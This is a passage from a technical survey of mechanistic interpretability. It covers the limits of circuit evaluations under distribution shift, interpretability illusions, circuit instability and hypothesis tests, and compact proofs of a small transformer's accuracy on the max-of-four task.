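The total variation distance TV(D, D′) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no input in common. For any score s between 0 and 1, the average under D′ minus the average under D is Σ s(x)(D′(x) − D(x)). This sum is largest when s is 1 wherever D′ gives an input more weight than D does and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals the total variation distance. The average score under D′ therefore lies within TV(D, D′) of the average under D.

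Suppose D is 98% English prose and 2% computer code, while users send 70% prose and 30% code, with the same mix of texts within each kind. The distance between the two is 0.28, so a circuit that disagrees with its model on 0.03% of D could, by this bound, disagree on up to 28.03% of what users send. A better bound here is 0.45%, because no input is more than 15 times as common among users as it is in D. That argument doesn't apply if users send texts that D never contains.

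For deployed language models, the distance is rarely known. The later prompts don't exist yet when researchers run the test. Even with samples from both distributions, the distance is hard to estimate when the texts are long. Two samples of 10,000 emails from the same source would probably have no emails in common, so comparing observed frequencies would give a distance of 1 when the true distance is 0.

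A classifier can at least show that two distributions are far apart. If a text is equally likely to come from either, no classifier can identify its source more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between them. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, the distance must be at least 0.9, which makes the bound almost useless. If a classifier does poorly, the distributions might be close, or a better classifier might separate them easily.

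Researchers often test circuits on sentences built from a few templates, like the one about Mary and John. These sentences are a negligible share of what people send to a language model, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. Anyone who applies the result more widely has to assume that the model works the same way on other inputs. Joshi and colleagues identify this as a question of transportability, which in causal inference means whether a finding from one population carries over to another.

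### Neurons and simplified models that mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an early case in which what a neuron seemed to detect depended on the text used to test it. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at which sentences activated each neuron most. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to detect questions about what a song means. Its top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates, and in the novels they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

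Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron or a combination of neurons. Both found one in 80% of the sets for single neurons, against 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources of sentences. Random combinations of neurons also had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same rate as single neurons.

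The researchers attribute this largely to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the same source lie in the same region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences that score highest in any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, and they will be different sentences for a different source. A simple classifier could also identify a sentence's source from its activations with high accuracy, so the total variation distances between the sources' activation distributions must be large. The study concerns labels people gave to neurons after reading examples, and such labels are weaker evidence than an intervention.

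In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The model had to predict the closing bracket when the matching opening one was at least ten positions back. They then simplified the second layer's attention using methods common in interpretability research. In one version, they kept only the few directions in which the attention head's internal vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

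The simplified model, with only four of 32 dimensions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did.

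A different simplification, which made the head put all its attention on its top choice instead of spreading it, failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's score of about 75%. So a simplification can pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another.

They repeated the experiment with larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time and counting only characters that the original model got right. The simplified models agreed with the originals consistently more often on Java than on the other languages, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The worst result was on words that had already appeared in the function, where simplifying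 one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unseen language. Further analysis suggested that this was an induction head. On unfamiliar text, such a head may depend on directions that vary little across the training data.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Circuits also depend on the prompts that researchers use to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran a standard automated method for finding circuits many times on slightly different data. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keeps the most important ones. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. The tasks were completing the sentence about Mary and John, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing "The war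 lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. When they paraphrased the prompts, the overlap averaged 0.80. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 89 at that level. They also used bootstrap resampling, which builds a new dataset by drawing prompts from the old one with replacement, so some repeat and others drop out. This changed the circuits more, and the overlap averaged 0.56. The paraphrasing average leaves out the verb task, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations of model and task that have both figures, the overlap averaged 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.43 for resampling.

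Paraphrasing was therefore the milder disturbance. This is odd if one imagines a single circuit that responds to a particular wording. The researchers trace the instability to variation between individual prompts. They calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that a typical connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The fast gradient estimates varied by more than their average. A circuit-finding method applies a cutoff to these noisy averages, so connections near the cutoff move in and out of the circuit.

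These figures need some care. For the Mary-and-John task, the Llama circuits found by resampling disagreed with the model's output on about two thirds of the prompts, so their instability says little about good explanations. The GPT-2 circuit for the same task is a fairer example. It disagreed on 11% of prompts, and its overlap under resampling was 0.67. At the other extreme, GPT-2's circuit for verbs had a perfect overlap of 1.00, but under the standard settings it consisted of one connection. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. That one-connection circuit was the only one of the eight they tabulated to pass. (*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee against a bounded version of this instability.)

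A circuit may still work on new prompts even if its list of connections is unstable. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this directly in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 (7B) and Llama-3.1 (8B). They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 other prompts, then on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit did worse than the new variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

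| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the box task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of the objects. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on held-out prompts of that kind, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A score of 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does. When only one circuit of a pair also works on the other's prompts, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. The fixed 5% cutoff could also have excluded connections needed for the other kind of prompt.

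The circuit for repeated sequences, the task usually explained by induction heads, transferred every time, although the test included only three variants. So changing the surface of a prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

The overlap between two circuits' lists of connections was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. Two circuits could overlap by only about half, which would look alarming in a stability test, and still each work on the other's prompts.

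Testing on a more varied D doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rai and colleagues used an equal mixture of addition and box prompts to find one circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone also scored 0.92 on addition, but −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, and 28% with both. A high score on the mixture was therefore consistent with two mechanisms side by side. A researcher who took the mixture for a single task would report one circuit and have no reason to look for a second mechanism.

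### Better than a random circuit?

A circuit's score on D is also hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues addressed this with formal hypothesis tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher rejects only if the data would be improbable under it. They tested the following null hypotheses at the usual 5% level.

- Equivalence: the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
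- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality, tested for each connection: removing it changes the score by more than removing a randomly added connection does, in over 90% of comparisons.
- Sufficiency: the circuit matches the model better than a random circuit does in fewer than 90% of comparisons.
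- Partial necessity: ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons.

For a good circuit, the tests should not reject the first three null hypotheses but should reject the last two. The researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were in compiled transformers like the one Miller and colleagues used, so the correct circuits were known. The other four were an induction circuit in a two-layer model, a four-layer model's circuit for predicting the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, and the GPT-2 small circuits for the Mary and John task and the later-years task.

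| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which it beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass | none, always tied |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear | 10% |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Later years | fail | fail | fail | 7% |

The result for the Python circuit is unclear. The paper's main table lists the circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from random ones.

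These strict tests can fail a circuit that closely matches the model and pass one that doesn't. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the margin. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would therefore fail, while one whose logit differences were 3 and 2 where the model's were 4 and 1 would outscore the model half the time and pass. A small sample also makes passing easier, because a circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis. The induction circuit passed the independence test on the 40 passages described earlier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

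The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two did so against random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The Python circuit lost this advantage when the random circuits could be drawn from anywhere in the model.

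So these circuits were far from arbitrary, but they weren't exact either. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-years circuit without making it less faithful, and about a fifth from the Mary-and-John circuit with little effect. They mostly used the circuits' original experimental setups, and they caution that conclusions can differ significantly across setups. In the partial necessity test, for example, ablating all of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating either of its two circuits when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, but not with zero ablation. Passing these tests therefore has the same limits as any other result on D.

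### Searching until something passes

In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues had to correct for testing many connections at once. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections. If none of them mattered and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 1,625 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which would lower the threshold for each connection to about one in 650,000.

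The same reasoning applies to whole circuits. Suppose a program searches k candidates and reports one that never disagrees with the model on n draws. A candidate with a true disagreement rate of p produces a clean sample with probability of about e^(−np), so the chance that any of the k bad candidates does so is at most k times that. Keeping this below 5% requires

n ≥ ln(20k) / p.

To rule out a disagreement rate above 0.03%, the search needs the following number of draws.

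| Candidates | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Every subset of GPT-2 small's connections | 75 million |

The formula covers every candidate on the list, so it holds even if the program chooses each candidate after seeing how the last one did. It is overly conservative for circuits that differ by only a few connections, since these tend to succeed or fail together. Testing on fresh data still requires far fewer draws. After a search of any length, 10,000 new draws are enough to test the one circuit it produced, provided that nobody used them in the search. If the circuit fails and the researcher revises it, those draws have become part of the search, and the next version needs new ones.

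Asiaee's simulations of this kind of selection show that the danger is practical. Researchers can also run a search without noticing, by trying several settings and publishing the best-looking circuit. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-years task in GPT-2 small by varying such settings, including the kind of ablation and the averaging method. Of the 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

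Candidate explanations are even harder to count when AI agents search for them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent searches for features that separate groups of prompts. A second agent proposes what a feature responds to, tests that explanation and revises it. The revision is useful, but each round fits the explanation to results the agent has already seen.

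Agreement with those results is also weak evidence that a claim is correct. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents built on four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 17 circuit components, human raters found that the three proprietary models' hypotheses almost always followed from the agents' own observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. But on the full benchmark, the best agent labeled components correctly only 79% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of components, so the comparison is rough, but an explanation can clearly fit everything an agent observed and still be wrong.

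Another way to evaluate agents is to compare their explanations with published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test based on six circuit studies by human researchers. Some of these published explanations may be unreliable. The six include the original studies of the Mary-and-John and later-years circuits, and Shi and colleagues found that versions of both circuits failed all three strict tests. An agent might also reproduce a famous explanation because its training data contained the paper. Having agents predict the effects of new interventions on prompts they have never seen avoids both problems.

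Held-out prompts from D still don't show what happens outside D. Rai and colleagues' score of 0.93 for questions about the first object came from held-out prompts, but the score dropped to 0.27 for questions about the eighth. Detecting that kind of failure requires withholding a whole kind of input from the search, as Friedman and colleagues did with programming languages. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of input the researcher thought to withhold.

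## What happened when a mechanism was turned into a proof?

Unlike a test on sampled inputs, a proof can rule out failures on untested inputs if it uses the weights to cover many inputs at once. Palumbo and colleagues did this for one attention pattern in their logic network. Gross and colleagues tried it on an entire small transformer. They worked out how the transformer does its task, used that account to shorten a proof of its accuracy, and recorded how much accuracy they could still prove at each proof length.

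### A network that finds the largest number

The network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no multi-layer perceptron, and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. On average, the trained models were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

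The researchers examined one model closely, then repeated their main measurements on all 151. The head attends from the last position to the four numbers, and the attention each number receives depends almost entirely on its size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. On the input 10, 49, 50, 12, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49.

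The head then copies what it attends to. Full attention to a number would raise that number's logit above the others by about 22 on average, so in this example the logit for 50 ends up about 12 higher than the logit for 49. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

The order of the numbers has only a minor influence on the output, as does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. When the researchers removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They therefore claim that the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it.

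### The two parts of each proof

The theorem is E[f(y, M(x))] ≥ b. The score f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the distribution D gives every input the same frequency, so the theorem guarantees that the model M has an accuracy of at least b.

Let C be the computation on the weights that each proof records. The general argument establishes that

C(M′) ≤ E[f(y, M′(x))] for every network M′ of this design.

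Running C on the trained network M then gives b. The general argument is short and the same for all 151 models, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C. This measure excludes the time they spent studying the network to invent C.

C avoids running the network on every input by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. It gives the omitted parts whichever of their possible values do the most damage, rather than resampling them from a random input. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. If the answer is still right, it must also be right in the intact network, because the omitted parts can do no more damage there.

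C sorts the 16.8 million inputs into groups and tests one worst case per group, because finding the worst values separately for each input would save no work. A group's worst case may be a combination of values that no real input produces. A group passes if its worst case gives the right answer, and b is the share of inputs in groups that pass.

### Fewer cases and weaker guarantees

Brute force puts every input in its own group and proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, in an estimated 2^47 operations. Jason Gross, who led the study, said on the podcast AXRP that this took about a minute (Filan, 2025, *40*).

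The next proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the input 20, 7, 63, 41, either the 20 or the 7 does more to promote a given wrong answer. If the network still scores 63 above that answer when the more harmful number fills both places, it must also do so on the original input. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, and the proof assumes the least favorable order for each.

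For this argument to give a useful guarantee, C has to calculate how the head can actually divide its attention. A cruder version could let the attention fall anywhere and still give a valid bound, because a weighted average is never worse than its worst component. But the worst case would then put no attention on the largest number, and the guaranteed accuracy would be 0%.

This proof is called cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It guarantees 95.31% accuracy in about 2^25 operations. By the same estimates, brute force could check only about four inputs with that many operations.

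The cubic proof saves more computation, compared with checking every input, as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. There are about 10^36 possible inputs of 20 numbers, and the researchers estimated that checking them all would take 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

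C can shorten the proof further by considering only two of the three numbers at a time. Suppose the largest number is 50 and C requires a gap of 6. C then treats all values of the third number from 0 to 44 as one case and assumes the worst effect any of them could have. If an input contains a number from 45 to 49, C counts the network as wrong on that input without checking it. Using a gap of 6 for all inputs would count 28% of them as wrong in advance, but C can choose different gaps for different groups. The resulting sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy and takes about 2^21 operations.

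### A worked example of the mean+diff trick

Considering two numbers at a time can also produce worst cases that contradict themselves. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the network is right if the lead is positive. Each variable has two possible values here:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 12 | 2 |
| f when x = 2 | 11 | 3 |
| g when z = 1 | −9 | 2 |
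| g when z = 2 | −8 | 0 |

Checking all eight combinations shows that the smallest lead is 2, so the network is always right. With 64 values per variable there would be 262,144 combinations, too many for a short proof to check. A short proof could instead find the smallest f and the smallest g separately, which takes about 8,000 checks. In the table, these minimums are 2 and −9, which add up to −7, so the proof would have to treat the network as wrong. But f is 2 only when y = 2, and g is −9 only when y = 1, so no input produces both.

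The mean+diff trick moves the part of g that depends on y over to f:

1. For each y, average g over z. The averages are −8.5 and 1.
2. Add these averages to f. The sums are 3.5 and 2.5 for y = 1, and 3 and 4 for y = 2. The smallest is 2.5.
3. Find how far g can fall below its average. The furthest is 1, when y = 2 and z = 2.
4. Subtract this from the smallest sum. The lead is at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

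This is slightly below the true minimum of 2, but it is positive, so the proof can certify that the network is right. The trick works because g depends mostly on y and only a little on z. In the real network, the researchers knew from their analysis which components barely vary with which numbers. Without the trick, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9%.

### What the extra detail bought

Gross and colleagues ran 102 versions of C on each model. The main ones appear below, with averages over the 151 models. "Low-rank" means the proof replaces a large table of numbers with a simpler approximation and bounds the error. For instance, the attention scores form a 64 × 64 table that is close to a single list of 64 scores, which rise with the size of the number.

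| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank attention, cruder error bound | 28.4% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
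| Low-rank direct path, cruder error bound | 0.0003% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Both low-rank | 61.0% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Attention matrices approximated separately | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| The same, with a low-rank direct path | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that would still be needed to describe the network's behavior if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were right. Brute force involves no such assumptions, so it needs a score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof divides the network into three tables of 64 × 64 entries and two of 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 entries, or roughly 2^14.

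The 0.0003% in the table is about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These are probably inputs that repeat one number four times, which C checks separately. There are 64 such inputs, and the seven or so left uncertified would be the ones that repeat small numbers the head fails to copy. For all other inputs, the error bound was too loose to certify anything.

The big reduction in computation came from the first step, from brute force to cubic, which needed little knowledge of the mechanism. Gross told Filan that it took only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to one token, with everything else treated as error. The low-rank proofs use more of the explanation but need about as many operations as the plain sub-cubic one. In larger networks, the number of operations for the approximated parts grows more slowly, but the total grows as fast as before. This is because the researchers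 found no way to handle the copying table with less computation, so every version of C still computes it in full.

Overall, the proofs that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Among proofs of one type, the guarantee was better for models that fit the explanation more closely. But more detailed explanations were used in shorter proofs, which give weaker guarantees because they discard more information about the network. A 70% guarantee from a short proof may therefore reflect better understanding than a 95% guarantee from a long one, so comparing the percentages requires taking proof length into account.

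### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (rectangular tables of weights), and the low-rank proofs approximate the product. In the model they studied most closely, the researchers first removed the simple structure from each matrix, such as the preference for larger numbers. What remained looked like random noise, and its effect on the product was tiny. Within any row of the leftover table, two scores differed by at most 1.85, while raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale.

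A short proof can't simply read off the 1.85, because multiplying the leftover matrices together is the work it is meant to avoid. It has to bound the product from cheaper information. The researchers tried several ways:

| How the proof bounds the leftover difference | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then find the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
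| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply those four figures | 43 |
| Take the root of the sum of squared entries in each matrix, and multiply those | 2,732 |
| Use a rule based on differences within rows, once | 5.67 |
| Use the same rule at every multiplication | 97 |

The attention score rises by only about 440 between 0 and 63. With an error of 2,732, the proof couldn't rule out that the head prefers 0 to 63. An error of 97 still covers nearly 14 steps, so a number 13 below the largest might get more attention than the largest. Only about 40% of inputs have no other number within 13 of the largest, not counting repeats of it. The proof that uses this rule guarantees 31.6% accuracy on average.

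The row-difference rule shows where the pessimism comes from. If a row a multiplies a matrix B, the rule says that

the largest difference in aB ≤ Σ |aₖ| × (the largest difference in row k of B).

Let a be (1, −1), and let both rows of B be (3, 0). The product is (3 − 3, 0 − 0), or (0, 0), so the true difference is 0. The rule gives 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6 because it ignores the minus sign and adds the two contributions instead of letting them cancel.

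Longer products make this worse. Each entry in the product of the four attention matrices is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. If the terms were all the same size with random signs, most would cancel, and the total would typically be about 181 times the size of one term. In the worst case, all the signs would agree and the total would be 32,768 times that size. The proof has to allow for the worst case unless it shows why these particular terms cancel.

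Filan asked what was wrong with just multiplying the matrices. Gross agreed that this doesn't take too much compute, even in large networks. Nonlinear functions between the matrices, as in a multi-layer perceptron, make the proof harder because it must also consider how those functions respond to each combination of inputs. The attention matrices are a simple version of a problem that is much harder to avoid elsewhere.

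Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, better interpretability alone won't close the gap between the actual error and the error that a short proof must allow for. Gross told Filan that essentially all of each proof deals with error terms, while working out what the idealized mechanism would do takes very little work. He compared this to explaining how a person grows. Describing the growth processes isn't enough to guarantee that someone will grow, because one must also show that nothing in the body acts as a poison.

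### What the theorem proves about the mechanism

The theorem is about the network's performance, and a mistaken explanation of how the network works can lower b but can't make the theorem false. The general argument covers every network of this design, including untrained ones and any that find the largest number by some other method. C might return only 0.01% for those networks, but their accuracy would be at least that. The mean+diff trick is also valid when a component varies more than the researchers thought.

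Any support for the explanation therefore has to come from how high b is for a proof of a given length, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to score explanations obtained by other means. It uses the bound to measure their accuracy and the length of the proof to measure their simplicity. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the empty hypothesis that the whole network computes the answer, but this method penalizes it because the corresponding proof is brute force and therefore long.

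However, a high bound supports only the parts of the explanation that the proof uses. The cubic proof does not use the claim that larger numbers attract more attention. A network that recognized the largest number in a different way, but still attended to it and copied it, could get the same 95%. The low-rank proofs do use the fact that one list of scores describes attention well, but none of the proofs uses the observation that these scores rise nearly in a straight line. Gross and colleagues remark that nothing would have led an automated search for short proofs to this pattern.

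The evidence that better explanations give better bounds is also modest. In the clearest case, researchers compared models by how closely a single list of scores described their attention. Models with a closer fit tended to have higher bounds under the same type of proof. But fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds, so a bound is a noisy measure of whether an explanation is right.

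The researchers compare their study with earlier work and write that they "formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm". Taken literally, this claims more than the theorem, which covers only accuracy. A theorem about the mechanism would have to describe internal steps. It might state that on every input in a certain group, the largest number gets at least 90% of the attention and the copying table then gives it the highest logit. The sub-cubic C already computes quantities like these, including the least attention that the largest number can receive in a group. Someone could publish those intermediate results as theorems about this network, because "attends to" and "copies" have exact definitions in a single attention layer. A claim such as "this head tracks the subject" would first need an exact definition of "tracks the subject".

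The proofs establish more than a measured accuracy would. A group passes only if the answer is right even when the unexplained parts take the worst values that C allows for. This is a kind of claim about a circuit under severe ablation. Because each group has to pass on its own worst case, errors can't cancel across inputs the way they did in the false hypotheses that passed causal scrubbing.

It also means that the network makes no mistakes at all in those groups. Filan objected that average accuracy is the wrong thing to prove if the worry is a rare disaster. Gross replied that the groups can be reweighted without changing the method. If users send inputs from some groups more often than they occur in D, the same results give a bound for the new frequencies. This partly solves the problem of changing distributions, as long as every new input still belongs to a group in the original proof.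 It doesn't help with groups where the proof failed. If someone deliberately chose inputs with two nearly equal numbers, the sub-cubic proof might guarantee nothing.

Sampling is still the better way to measure accuracy on D. A large random sample would give an estimate close to 99.9%, while the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 70.2%. The proof is useful to someone who needs to know that a described set of inputs contains no exceptions.

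Even for this toy network, the certificate is not quite finished. The general arguments are written on paper, not in a formal proof language such as Lean, and the published argument for the sub-cubic procedure is only a sketch. The theorems also concern exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds its results when it runs the network and C. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to handle the rounding but left that for later work.

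### Perceptrons, language models and the limits of the method

Gross and his coauthors list the study's main limits: they tested a single toy task on networks with one attention layer and no multi-layer perceptron, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. In his interview with Filan, Gross described what he and others had done since.

In one follow-up, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied a network that has a multi-layer perceptron and performs modular addition, the remainder task from Palumbo and colleagues' second case. The earlier explanation used sines and cosines to treat numbers as angles on a circle, but it didn't explain what the perceptron does. According to Gross, the perceptron approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin box, and the output adds up the boxes.

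The curve repeats with each turn around the circle, so the area under a full turn is the same wherever the turn begins. Because of this symmetry, the proof doesn't need a separate integral for each possible answer, and most of what remains is to show that one integral is positive. For this part of the network, the length of the proof is roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, while brute force needs roughly the product of the two. With 10,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, that would be about 20,000 operations instead of 100 million.

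The guarantee was again weak, though. Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and in the trained network these errors largely cancel. The researchers didn't know why, so the proof had to allow for the errors adding up. Gross said that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found he had misunderstood something about the network. Another follow-up extended the method to networks that carry out group operations. Both follow-ups used the first study's techniques for bounding errors unchanged, but each needed a new explanation of its mechanism.

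In early 2025 Gross was also supervising a four-week-old project on language models. It used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The plan was to calculate the loss the model would have if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then bound how far the real model's loss could be from that figure. To avoid doing this for every text, the proof would handle each feature separately and check how much the two features in each pair affect each other. A million features would make about 500 billion pairs, and Gross conceded that the method might not take any less computation than brute force.

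He expected the resulting bounds to be vacuous in any case. The team wanted to see which pairs of features would contribute the most error to a proof, because large interactions would show where the crosscoder's account of the model was incomplete. This approach tracks error as a proof would, but without providing a guarantee. Gross said the wider project had shifted in the same direction, from trying to prove things about networks to mainly measuring explanations.

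He thought current interpretability does very badly by that measure. It allows proofs that are slightly shorter than brute force and give good bounds, or much shorter proofs whose bounds are barely better than vacuous. Researchers can discover real structure in a network without being able to rule out everything else that might be going on, so he didn't take this as a verdict on the field. But he recommended explaining whole networks on whole datasets, because running a few chosen prompts already takes little compute, and explaining one small behavior on them shortens a proof very little.

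Gross did not expect useful short proofs about deployed language models unless developers train the models to make proof easier. Without that, he thought a proof could do little more than run the model on every text and skip some near duplicates, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalization of a word. If the stakes were high enough, developers might accept the downsides of changing a model to fit a partial explanation of it. He was advising projects that fine-tune small networks to suppress the noise that proofs can't handle. Some noise is harder to remove because it comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so he suggested reorganizing the network to prevent its parts from interfering, instead of leaving this to luck. He saw no fundamental obstacle to this but expected it to take a lot of difficult work.

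The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original study, is less hopeful. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long term. ARC still values the study as a starting point for alternatives, such as arguments that assume errors combine in a typical way rather than the worst possible way.

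## Can proofs decide between rival explanations?

The proofs that Gross and colleagues compared all used the same explanation, at different levels of detail. Their method might also be used to choose between conflicting explanations. If researchers turn each explanation into a proof about the same network, a proof based on the better explanation should guarantee higher accuracy for the same amount of computation. Researchers have tried this with conflicting explanations of small networks that learn to combine permutations.

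### Combining permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging a fixed number of objects. A row of three cards has six permutations, counting the one that leaves every card in place. Doing one permutation and then another is equivalent to doing a single permutation, called their product. Suppose y swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2, and x swaps the cards in positions 2 and 3. The product xy, which means doing y and then x, moves the card in position 1 to position 3, the card in position 2 to position 1, and the card in position 3 to position 2. Doing x first gives a different result, because it moves the card in position 1 to position 2.

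A set with such a product is called a group if one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Most of the networks in the dispute learned S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Each network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output their product xy, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for x and one for y, adds them, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This output raises or lowers the logit of every candidate answer z by an amount that depends on a third stored number. The dispute is about what these stored numbers represent and how they combine to give the right answer.

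### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. For three cards, these can be the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, because they rearrange its corners just as permutations rearrange the cards. The trace of such a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is largest for the permutation that changes nothing.

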